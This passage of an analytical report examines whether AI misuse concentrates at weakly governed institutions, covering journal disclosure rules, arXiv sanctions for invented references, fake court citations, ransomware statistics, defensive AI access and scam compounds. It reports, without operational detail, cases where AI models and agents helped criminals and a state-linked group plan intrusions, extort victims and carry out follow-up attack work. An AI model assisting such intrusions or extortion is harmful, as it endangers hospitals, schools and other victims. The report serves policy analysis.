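Wang's point about measurement also has some merit, because some journals collect disclosures through the submission form or a cover letter, which readers never see. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found AI disclosures in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 biomedical journals. That is more than 50 times the rate He and Bu found in print, although the two samples cover different journals. He and Bu reply that a disclosure readers can't see gives the public no transparency. Surveys also put researchers' use of AI at between 50% and 76%, so a 5.7% disclosure rate means that only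 roughly one user in ten disclosed it.

Authors who disclose AI use risk making reviewers more suspicious, while keeping quiet carries almost no risk. Many are reluctant to disclose, which He and Bu describe as a cautious approach. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, was harsher, telling Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn wants publishers to remove ambiguous exemptions, such as the one for "light editing", because they leave honest authors unsure what to report.

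### What editors can check

Some journal editors doubt that they can enforce these rules. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an August 2026 panel of editors, mostly from statistics journals. The editors relied heavily on authors' honesty and identified no dependable way to detect undisclosed AI use. Minge Xie, who co-edits a data science journal, argued that journals can't police AI use and should judge the work on its merits.

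The panel also gave examples in which a journal's written AI policy was a poor guide to its standards. The *Annals of Statistics*, a leading journal, had no AI-specific policy, but its ordinary rules on integrity and confidentiality still applied. Xie once rejected a manuscript after noticing a fabricated reference, which required careful reading but no AI policy. The publisher Wiley forbids reviewers to generate reports with AI, yet Paul Albert, who co-edits a Wiley journal, received an evidently AI-written report that recommended acceptance.

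The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI disclosure statement in every paper they publish, according to Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*. They stress that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. Journals more commonly require a statement only if the author used AI, so a missing statement could mean that the author used none or ignored the rule. When every paper needs a statement, an editor can easily check that it is there, and an author who wants to hide AI use has to write a false statement instead of omitting one. The editor still can't tell whether the statement is true, but a small journal could adopt the same requirement at almost no cost.

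### Do weaker journals have fewer rules?

Lower-ranked journals are less likely to have rules on AI, at least in medicine. *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the top 200 medical journals in a citation-based ranking with 140 drawn at random from the roughly 7,000 others. In July 2024, 95% of the top journals gave authors some guidance on AI, compared with 87% of the lower-ranked sample.

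The gap was wider for rules from the journal or its publisher, which 80% of the top journals had, compared with 52% of the others. More of the lower-ranked journals only pointed authors to guidance from outside bodies, such as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Among journals with guidance, top and lower-ranked journals covered about the same number of topics.

The gap in basic rules between strong and weak journals may be closing. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* found AI policies at all 13 core orthopaedic and general biomedical journals in its sample and at 16 of 19 subspecialty journals. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals required disclosure, so strong and weak journals could differ little on this rule.

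Regional journals are harder to assess. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 11 medical journals, including some from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and had trouble finding or verifying AI rules at some of them, particularly outside North America and Europe. They reasonably counted this difficulty as a finding, since authors can't follow a rule they can't find. But they chose the journals based on their own knowledge of the field, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

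This evidence measures paperwork more than governance capacity. A predatory journal can copy the standard paragraph on AI disclosure as easily as any other journal, and has good reason to, because the paragraph makes it look respectable. Nearly every journal will soon have an AI policy, so having one will be as uninformative as having a national AI strategy is for a country. The number of papers each journal queried, rejected or retracted under its policy would be more useful.

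### arXiv tightens its rules

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so they have less staff time for each paper than most journals. arXiv is the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (arXiv notice, *Attention Authors*, 2025).

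AI writing was more common in review articles than in other papers, but most of it was in the other papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates LLM use over three years at 21.4% in computer science reviews and 14.0% in other computer science papers. In 2025 there were about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers. At those rates, about 2,600 reviews and 20,000 other papers involved an LLM, so banning all reviews would have removed only about 12% of the total. A ban would also affect nearly half of the papers in the computers and society section, but only 3% of those on computer vision.

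The paper concludes that the restriction makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. That seems right about the volume, but the rule has one practical advantage, which is that a moderator can recognise a review article without having to prove who wrote it. The drawback is that the rule treats a careful human review exactly like one a chatbot produced in ten minutes.

arXiv's rule also leaves the checking to journals and conferences, whose standards vary widely. Unless arXiv judges which venues count, a predatory journal's acceptance could get a review onto the server, and paper mills could start selling access to arXiv.

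In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what an LLM wrote, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors must get new papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will accept them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition typically ends after three such papers.

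Sigurðsson described the ban as enforcement of existing standards rather than a new rule. That approach is sensible, since the broad standards already existed and had not stopped the misuse. Invented references are also a sensible choice of evidence, because they are much easier to prove than undisclosed AI writing, and honest authors who used an LLM to fix their English have little to fear. But arXiv publicised the ban badly, and it can't deter authors who haven't heard of it. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced it in a thread on X, not on a formal page of the arXiv site.

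### Can arXiv punish enough people?

arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about double its monthly volume in 2020. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit of references found that most invented ones got past arXiv's moderators, also estimated how widely they were spread. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched to a real work rose by 3.6 percentage points. At 30,000 submissions a month, that is roughly 1,100 papers.

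Suppose, for illustration, that arXiv's staff can investigate 50 cases a month. An author who submits an invented reference would then have less than a 5% chance of punishment, and the expected penalty would be about half a month's ban. Reese Richardson, who led the study of paper-mill brokers, raised this problem with Times Higher Education. Each case takes staff time and may lead to an appeal, but if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, still welcomed the ban because, in her view, publishing has plenty of rules and few ways of enforcing them.

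arXiv has an algorithm that identifies suspicious papers, and readers can report others. Proving misconduct to a standard that justifies a year's exclusion is slower and probably harder. arXiv could instead return any paper with untraceable references and ask the author to correct them. This sanction would be much milder but would reach far more people, and Becker's evidence on crime suggests that the likelihood of punishment often matters more than its severity. Paper mills would then check their references before submitting, which would make their papers harder to spot but would at least keep invented references out of the literature.

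Even well-run servers struggle to keep such checks working. Sigurðsson said that tools are hard to test and deploy because they soon become useless as AI improves and users adapt to each new measure. A server that relies on a handful of volunteers would have even more trouble keeping up.

### Submissions triple at a small server

engrXiv, a small preprint server for engineering, saw its submissions grow within a few months from an average of 60 a month to nearly 200. Its staff attribute the increase to LLMs. Many of the papers came from "independent researchers" with no institution, who may not be real people, and the volunteer moderators were overwhelmed. Each bad paper that gets through also costs the server money for hosting and for a permanent identifier.

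The server planned to examine likely AI-written submissions more closely and to ask some unaffiliated authors to prove who they are. Its staff expect this to slow publication and flag some legitimate work. They are reluctant to exclude unaffiliated authors because good engineering research also happens outside universities.

engrXiv's experience fits the idea that small institutions overload first, but it doesn't show that anyone moved there from arXiv. Submissions also rose at arXiv, so general growth is an adequate explanation.

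Displacement would be hard to rule out, though, because arXiv is so much larger than engrXiv. engrXiv's extra 140 papers a month equal less than 0.5% of arXiv's monthly submissions. If one in 200 authors switched from arXiv to engrXiv, arXiv's totals would hardly change, but engrXiv's workload would more than triple. Researchers would have to follow individual authors or manuscripts to detect this movement.

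### Did arXiv's newcomers go elsewhere?

One change at arXiv did allow a test of displacement. arXiv has long required new authors to be endorsed, and in most fields an institutional email address was enough to qualify automatically. Now they also need an earlier paper in the same field. This rule took effect in December 2025 for mathematics and on 21 January 2026 for everything else. Newcomers who don't meet both requirements need an established author to vouch for them.

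Wenchang Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, compared the number of first-time submitters before and after the change in 143 subject categories. Their rate of entry fell by about 13% overall. The decline was much larger in some fields:

| Field | Change in first-time submitters |
|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −49% |
| Economics | −49% |
| Computer science | −21% |
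| Mathematics | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| Physics | −6% (not statistically significant) |

Wang then looked at bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, which had not changed its rules. Its daily submissions rose from 178 to 202 after 21 January. Wang concludes that biologists who could not get an endorsement at arXiv took their papers to bioRxiv.

The numbers only weakly support this. First-time submitters in arXiv's quantitative biology section fell from 3.3 a day to 1.5, about two fewer a day, while bioRxiv gained about 24 papers a day. Even if every missing newcomer had posted a paper on bioRxiv, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase. The period before the change probably also included the Christmas holidays, when fewer people submit papers. The rise at bioRxiv does rule out the other explanation Wang wanted to exclude, that biologists had stopped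 writing preprints.

Some newcomers probably did move elsewhere, judging by which fields lost them. Wang attributes the differences between fields to co-authorship, arguing that newcomers find an endorser more easily where people collaborate widely. But mathematics has the sparsest co-authorship network in the table and lost few newcomers. Another explanation is that biologists and economists have good alternatives in bioRxiv and SSRN, while mathematicians and physicists mostly don't. If so, the payoff model from earlier in the report is right that people leave when moving is easy.

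bioRxiv is not a weaker institution than arXiv, though. It also screens submissions, and its papers had a lower rate of invented references. Economics would be a better case to study, because many economists post their work on SSRN, which had about five times arXiv's rate. If economics newcomers who left arXiv began posting on SSRN, and their papers had more invented references than those of other newcomers there, that would be evidence that misuse moved somewhere less able to stop it. Wang didn't test this.

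The endorsement rule also excludes newcomers who don't know an established author, and many of them will have written good papers. A paper mill working with a compromised academic might find an endorser more easily than an honest researcher in a country with few arXiv authors. So the fall in newcomers doesn't show how much misuse the rule prevented, and it wouldn't show how much misuse had moved elsewhere even if the destination were clear.

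Evidence of this kind is scarce in general. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. It found good evidence that institutions had introduced new controls, but much less evidence of how people adapted to them.

### Courts, where citations are easy to check

Courts are much better placed to enforce their rules than journals or preprint servers. A lawyer has a strong motive to look up the cases the other side cites, since exposing an invented one may win the argument. The judge can also check them and punish the offender directly. If enforcement alone were enough, there should be few invented citations in court filings.

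Fabricated citations keep appearing in court filings, and people without a lawyer are the least able to catch them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. They also stand to gain the most from AI, because many can't get legal help any other way. A federal court in Virginia observed in 2025 that AI tools help these litigants write longer filings but also make those filings more likely to contain invented law.

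Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examines about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025 and finds that the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3% before generative AI became widespread to 16.9% afterwards. The increase remained after adjustment for earlier trends. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers.

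That share is also the base rate we need to interpret records of invented citations. The best-known collection is legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving AI-invented material. We can learn little from the share of those cases that involves people without lawyers until we know what share of all cases they bring.

As a hypothetical example, suppose self-represented people account for half of all recorded cases of fake citations and bring 16.9% of lawsuits. The odds of being self-represented are then 1 to 1 among the recorded cases and 0.169 to 0.831, or about 0.2 to 1, among all lawsuits. Their rate of recorded fake citations is therefore about 5 times that of people with lawyers. The older share of 11.3% would give almost 8 times, so an outdated base rate would exaggerate the ratio by more than half. Lawsuits are also an imperfect denominator, because a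 litigant who files ten long documents has more opportunities to cite a fake case than one who files two.

Detection bias may make the records overstate how much more often self-represented people make this mistake, whereas it makes a weak journal's records understate its fraud. A self-represented person who sues a large company faces lawyers with the time and databases to check every citation, while two small firms opposing each other may check less carefully.

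AI errors also occur at large firms. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 report in *The New York Times* that Sullivan & Cromwell, a top law firm, had acknowledged errors caused by AI in a court filing. Large firms make a great many filings, and calculating their error rate would require knowing how many.

Courts have responded with heavier sanctions because, as a federal court in Indiana found in 2025, lighter ones had not deterred people. *Who Checks the Citations?* objects that sanctions come after the event, vary from court to court and leave the underlying causes in place. This objection is serious for self-represented people. Becker's model assumes that offenders weigh the risk of punishment, but someone who thinks the citations are real sees no risk. A first-time filer may also never return to court, and so has little chance to apply the lesson. Sanctions should work better on lawyers,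 who know the rules and have a licence and a reputation to lose.

A check at filing would reach both groups. Court staff could check each citation against a database and return any document that cites a nonexistent case before the other side spends money answering it.

Courts are also a case where AI misuse is concentrated, but there is little reason to expect stricter courts to push it to more lenient ones. The weakness lies with the person using the AI, and a litigant who trusts a chatbot's citations isn't looking for a court that doesn't check them.

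### Schools, where misuse is hard to prove

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay usually can't confirm it the way a court can check a citation in a legal database. The pupil can deny it, and the teacher may have a hundred other essays to mark. A rule against AI-written homework is therefore hard to enforce even at a well-funded school, and probably harder where teachers haven't been trained in what to look for.

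Schools' own records of cheating can't show whether the lack of an AI policy leads to more cheating, because of detection bias. A school without a rule has no breaches to report, so it will look better than one that bans AI-written homework and trains its teachers to spot it.

A missing policy in a poor district is a sign of low governance capacity, but it isn't evidence that pupils there misuse AI more. A better measure would compare pupils' marks for homework with their marks for supervised work in the same subject, before and after chatbots became common. If a lack of rules encourages misuse, the gap between the two marks should have grown faster at schools without rules. The comparison would need to allow for teachers who encourage pupils to use AI at home, because their pupils' homework marks could rise without any cheating.

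## Do attackers who use AI pick the least defended organisations?

A school can suspend a pupil who breaks its rules and a journal can ban an author, but an organisation can't expel a criminal who breaks into its network from abroad. Against outsiders, governance capacity mostly means closing the easy ways in, spotting intruders and removing them. Amazon's firewall attacker moved on when a network did these things well, which suggests that criminals who use AI end up attacking the weakest organisations. But the figures on who gets attacked seem to conflict, largely because each source counts something different.

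### The security poverty line

The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for organisations that can't afford effective security, usually because they have little money for IT. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), a post on the blog Idoneous Security, Nather describes how a small budget leads to weak security. If an organisation has only one IT employee, that person spends the day fixing faults and setting up new machines, and has no time to maintain its defences. The organisation relies on outside suppliers, who end up deciding which risks it takes. It keeps old hardware until it breaks, shares networks with partners and leaves back doors open to make administration easier. Untangling such a system can double the cost of replacing it, so the organisation keeps it.

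Nather also found that $2,000 would buy mostly the oldest and least effective products, such as firewalls and antivirus software, and no network monitoring. An organisation below the line may therefore have some protection against break-ins but little chance of noticing one. It will under-report attacks for the same reason that a weak journal under-reports fraud.

In a later talk, Nather said organisations below the security poverty line lack expertise and influence as well as money, according to a summary by Jisc, which provides technology services to UK universities. A small clinic may know exactly what is wrong with its software and still be unable to make the supplier fix it. The talk also cited a survey that asked security experts for the minimum set of tools an organisation needs, and their lists ranged from four tools to 31. The security poverty line is therefore a useful description,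 but nobody can count the organisations below it until experts agree where it lies.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the phrase "target-rich, cyber-poor" for hospitals, schools and water utilities. CISA's *Target Rich, Cyber Poor* argues that attackers see them as highly profitable. Weak defences make an attack more likely to succeed, and "target-rich" means that success is also worth a lot to the attacker. A hospital that can't open its patient records has a strong reason to pay a ransom quickly, whereas a badly defended flower shop may have nothing worth a ransom. Local governments are in much the same position. Most lack the money to defend themselves or even to detect attacks, according to Dark Reading's *CISA Addresses 'Cyber Poor' Small Biz, Local Government*.

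CISA gives no attack rates to support the phrase. The numbers in its post are counts of its own contacts with these sectors, which rose from nearly 6,700 in 2023 to more than 9,400 in 2024.

### Small victims, large targets

The broadest collection of cases is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecoms company. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. A breach is an incident in which somebody unauthorised definitely obtained data. Nearly a hundred police forces, insurers, security firms and other bodies supplied the cases. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, up from 44% a year earlier. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew had fewer than 1,000 employees.

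The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), suggests that ransomware gangs do not prefer small organisations. Its interviewers asked a random sample of businesses about any breaches or attacks in the previous 12 months, so the results include businesses that nobody attacked.

| Size of UK business | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime | Cyber crime as a share of those attacked |
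|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 42% | 17% | 40% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | 24% | 52% |
| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% | 70% |

The middle columns differ because "any breach or attack" includes failed attempts, while "cyber crime" covers only incidents that meet the legal definition. Both rates rise with organisation size. Among charities, cyber crime also rises with income, affecting 10% of those with low incomes and 34% of those with high incomes.

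Verizon and DSIT can both be right, because small organisations vastly outnumber large ones. Suppose a country has 9,900 small organisations and 100 large ones, and ransomware hits 2% of the small ones and 8% of the large ones in a year. That is 198 small victims and 8 large ones. Small organisations make up 96% of the victims, although a large one is four times as likely to be hit.

When 96% of victims are small organisations, there are 24 small victims for every large one. A small organisation would be at greater risk than a large one only if there were fewer than 24 small organisations for each large one. Rich economies have hundreds. At 500 to one, a large organisation would be about 21 times as likely to be a victim (500 / 24).

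That figure is too rough to rely on because Verizon's cases aren't a random sample. The risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix that a breach enters Verizon's data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and the case reached a contributor. He warns against reading the 48% as an organisation's chance of being hit by ransomware. In the UK survey, only 1% of businesses reported a ransomware attack during the year, down from 3% in each of the two previous years.

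Detection bias also affects the survey, which counts only what organisations noticed and were willing to report. Large businesses are better at noticing, and 76% of them have a formal plan for responding to incidents, against 21% of micro businesses. For the true rates of cyber crime to be equal, micro businesses would have to miss nearly two-thirds of the crimes against them even if large ones missed none. They could conceivably miss that many stolen passwords, but it is hard to believe they would miss that many ransomware attacks, because the attacker demands money.

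The larger problem is the choice of denominator. A company with 500 employees offers criminals far more opportunities than a shop with five. If each employee had the same independent chance of exposing the organisation to cyber crime, the survey's rates would imply a yearly chance of 3.7% per employee at the shop and 0.13% at the company, a 28-fold difference. The assumption is crude, since a shop's shared inbox may attract as much fraudulent email as a whole department's. But it shows that measuring risk per employee instead of per organisation can change which kind of organisation looks worse off.

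The last column of the table shows that the share of attacked businesses that became victims of a crime rises with size, from 40% to 70%, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that small organisations fall more easily. Part of the reason must be that a large business faces many attempts a year and becomes a victim if just one succeeds. A count of attempts would show whether each one is more likely to fail at a large business, but few businesses keep one.

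Small organisations seem to cope worse once an attacker is inside. The security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, and its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) finds that organisations with 100 to 250 employees are falling further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypt data. The survey covers only victims, so it can't show which organisations are more likely to be attacked. Its smallest size class is also too large to include most of the organisations Nather had in mind.

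Ransomware gangs publish lists of their victims. These lists don't depend on what victims notice or report, but the gangs have a reason to exaggerate. SOCRadar, a security firm, reports that Verizon compared such lists with payments into criminals' cryptocurrency wallets and found that only about 9% of a gang's listed victims had paid, compared with 31% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's own cases. SOCRadar takes this as a sign that gangs pad the lists, but gangs may also mostly name the victims who refuse to pay. Either way, the lists are a poor sample of the organisations that gangs attack.

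### How AI-assisted attackers end up with weak victims

Amazon's report helps explain how the firewall attacker ended up at softer targets. The attacker used AI to write plans with expected success rates, time estimates and priorities, which are roughly the terms of the payoff model. But the attacker did not start by looking for weak organisations. AWS describes the targeting as opportunistic, and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted that the attacker showed little interest in particular countries or industries. The attacker tried the same few methods on every firewall the scan could reach, and the methods worked on the weakly protected ones.

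This kind of filtering produces concentration even though the attacker doesn't choose victims. It also leaves little room for entry attempts to shift from one organisation to another, because the attacker was already trying every network. Jisc summarises Nather as arguing that being better defended than a neighbour isn't enough, because there are enough attackers to target everyone.

Displacement towards less defended organisations becomes more plausible after the break-in, when the attacker has to spend time on each victim. Inside some networks the attacker obtained complete databases of passwords and looked for backup systems, which Amazon thinks may have been preparation for ransomware. Elsewhere the attacker's notes record repeated failures because the victim had fixed the flaw or closed the route. The attacker couldn't adapt when the AI's plan failed, which left more time for less defended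 networks. AI agents that do this follow-up work themselves, as one apparently did for the criminals who attacked British schools in September 2026, reduce the time an attacker must spend on each victim, and a criminal with enough agents can pursue every victim at once.

Reports from AI companies give some idea of who the victims are. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Most of these types of organisation fit CISA's phrase fairly well.

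The report covers one criminal, though, and Anthropic can see only how people use its own models. Such reports miss offenders who run downloadable models on their own computers. The firewall attacker used at least two AI providers, so each would have seen only part of the campaign. Companies also choose which cases to publish and may prefer striking ones.

Verizon's evidence is broader and less dramatic. The typical attacker in its data sought AI help with 15 known attack techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Almost all the AI-assisted malware used already common methods. The median technique had 55 existing examples of malware that did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved methods with one example or none. So up to late 2025, AI mostly gave more people access to attacks for which defences already existed. That helps criminals most against organisations that haven't put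 those defences in place. Verizon adds that AI had improved at finding and exploiting software flaws by the time it published, so its figures probably understate what attackers can do now.

Interviewees in the UK survey thought phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money, had become easier and more frequent. Yet the share of businesses reporting any phishing fell from 42% to 38% over two years. The survey could miss a large rise in volume, because a business that received one phishing message counts the same as one that received a thousand. But the fall suggests that AI hasn't brought phishing to many businesses that had previously escaped it.

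### When the prize outweighs the defence

Some attackers want something that only a strong organisation has. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in only a few cases. A criminal looking for quick money would have found easier victims. Good defences at a chemical company may stop a spy from stealing its designs, but they won't send the spy to a badly defended school, which doesn't have them.

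Motives in Verizon's data differ by type of victim. Practically all breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff had a financial motive. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities and 33% of those in public administration. Few countries have more capacity to defend their networks than Singapore, but an espionage group got into its telecoms networks, and the response involved more than 100 defenders from several government agencies. The telecoms companies noticed the intruders themselves, which a weaker victim might not have done.

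Criminals who want money also attack very large companies. Verizon describes the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as the most economically damaging in British history. The attack interrupted the business for five weeks, cost an estimated £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 other organisations. In the same year, a criminal group stole the personal data of more than five million customers of the airline Qantas and published it when nobody paid. Verizon doesn't attribute either attack to AI, so they show only that criminals will attack well-resourced companies if the potential payoff is large enough.

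The thieves got Qantas's data through another company's platform. Third parties such as software suppliers were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30% a year earlier. This fits the weakest-link model, but counting breaches by victim obscures the pattern, because an attack like the one on Qantas then looks like evidence that strong organisations are breached too.

Size is a weakness against fraud with deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice. In 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all fakes. Staff in a multinational routinely take instructions from senior people they have never met, while the bookkeeper of a ten-person firm probably sits near the boss. A firm that small also rarely has $25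 million to send.

Arup's loss resembles other attacks that begin with a conversation. Verizon found that a significant number of high-profile ransomware attacks in its latest data started with pretexting, in which a criminal invents a story to get an employee's help, often over the phone. Help desks are an obvious target because their job is to help. A company can spend heavily on technical defences and still let an intruder in if nobody has told the help desk when to refuse a request.

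Weak defences seem to matter most to criminals who will take money from anyone, which includes most of those who attack small organisations. They matter much less to spies and to criminals pursuing a particular large sum. AI lowers costs for all these attackers, but nothing in these cases shows that it has made strong organisations safer by drawing attackers toward weak ones.

### Who gets the defensive AI?

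Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and the organisations that get it first will have an advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

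If Epoch AI is right, the early users gained less than the publicity implied, because defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. In that case, keeping the model from criminals would have mattered more than giving it to a few companies. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders somewhat, because it lets a security team work out which flaws to fix first.

Small organisations could benefit from the model without using it. When a software company uses it to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from that flaw, including dental practices that have never heard of Project Glasswing. This is an upstream control, a safeguard at a shared supplier that protects many institutions at once. It protects only those who install the update, and attackers can study a published update to learn what was wrong with the old version.

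Organisations install updates slowly. Verizon examined data from more than 13,000 organisations on flaws that CISA lists because attackers are known to exploit them. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of these flaws per organisation rose from 11 to 16. In June 2026, about two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. That gap isn't much longer than a typical organisation takes to fix a single known flaw.

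Verizon doesn't break these figures down by size. They come from scanning tools, which an organisation below the security poverty line may not run, so small organisations are probably slower to fix flaws than the figures suggest. But a week after detection, between 60% and 70% of the listed flaws were still open, however mature the organisation. If AI lets criminals exploit new flaws within days, many strong organisations will be exposed alongside the weak ones, and differences in capacity will matter less during that first week.

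Some AI companies have since offered help to the public sector. In June 2026 Anthropic invited US states and other government agencies to join a group of up to 100 members that would use Mythos for defence (GovTech, *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos*, 2026). In September the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) started a pilot with OpenAI to bring defensive AI to state and local governments (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026).

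A capped programme will probably attract governments that already have somebody to run it. Nather's list of what $2,000 could buy in 2011 included a scanner that finds problems its owner can't afford to fix. A much better AI scanner leaves a town with one IT employee in the same position, unless the AI can also make the repairs and somebody trusts it to.

### A shared defence loses its funding

CIS also runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a shared service that provides central defence for institutions that could not afford their own. It warns state and local governments about ransomware and other attacks, recommends defences and collects data from sensors on members' networks. Federal money helped keep membership free for more than 20 years, but the funding agreement expired on 30 September 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends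 as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025).

Nick Andersen of CISA defended the change as "putting the power directly into the hands" of state and local partners, in Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). CISA promised to support them directly, but the administration had already cut CISA's staff heavily, and many local officials didn't know how much they could rely on it, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026.

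By then MS-ISAC had shrunk from 18,574 members to 5,618, a fall of about 70%. The remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined on their own and 2,895 whose state paid for them. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. CIS gave free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

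When CIS announced the fees, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the cheapest membership costs $1,495 a year. That is 0.03% of the budget of a town that spends $5 million. Some governments had already set their budgets when CIS introduced the fee, and others evidently didn't think the service was worth paying for. Kentucky left after concluding that membership was not an effective return on investment.

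The loss of protection was probably smaller than the loss of members. MS-ISAC's data from members' devices and sensors fell only slightly, and when CIS began removing members who hadn't paid, it started with those who used few of its services. Many of the 18,574 may have hardly used their membership. But a town with no security staff has nobody to read a ransomware alert, so the members who used the service least may include some of the most exposed.

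Federal policy on using federal cybersecurity grants to pay for MS-ISAC membership has also kept changing. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which administers the grants, said that governments could not spend them on membership fees that bundle services (SC Media, *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding*, 2026). CIS has since announced that the grants can pay for MS-ISAC membership. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to restore the annual funding. In a September survey of cyber threats, state technology chiefs named unreliable funding and local governments' smaller resources among their main concerns (StateScoop, *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds*, 2026).

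The cut could provide a better test of the hypothesis than any of the attack figures above. Fifteen states pay for membership for all their local governments, so a small town there kept its membership whatever its own budget or competence. Researchers could compare ransomware attacks on those towns with attacks on similar towns in states that left, before and after September 2025. They would need a count from outside MS-ISAC, such as public reports of closed schools and town halls, because a town that leaves no longer shares its data. States that pay for their towns may also defend them better in other ways, so the trend before the cut matters. More attacks on the towns that lost the service would show that it had protected them. If attacks on the towns that kept it also fell below their earlier trend, some attackers had probably moved to the towns that lost it.

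## Do online fraud operations move to places with little policing?

In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity to parts of Myanmar's border region where gangs ran online fraud from huge office buildings. Later that month, under pressure from China, militias in the area freed more than 7,000 people from the buildings, according to The Record's *Southeast Asian cyber fraud industry at ‘inflection point’ as it expands globally*. Governments have raided, sanctioned and prosecuted the same industry many times since. Unlike the ransomware figures, these crackdowns make it possible to compare known offenders before and after enforcement.

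### Inside a scam compound

A scam compound is a guarded site where a landlord rents space to several fraud companies. The landlord supplies offices, dormitories and food, and arranges protection from local officials. Most landlords speak Chinese, according to Mina Chiang of the British group Humanity Research Consultancy, cited in CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global*. Compounds multiplied during the COVID-19 pandemic, when casinos and hotels stood empty. *Compound crime* (2025), a study by the organised-crime research network GI-TOC, reports that gangs brought in workers from online gambling and forcibly recruited tens of thousands more.

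*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance baiting, or pig butchering, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders, 115 of them low-level workers whom gangs had mostly trafficked, and identifies more than 500 suspected scam locations in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% did the messaging. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the business. Managers threatened workers who missed their quotas and overcharged them for amenities, so that debt also kept them there.

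Many online fraud compounds are in border districts or in special economic zones, where a government offers businesses lighter taxes and rules. UNODC (2025), an April study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, found that after crackdowns, operations keep reappearing in business parks built for online crime.

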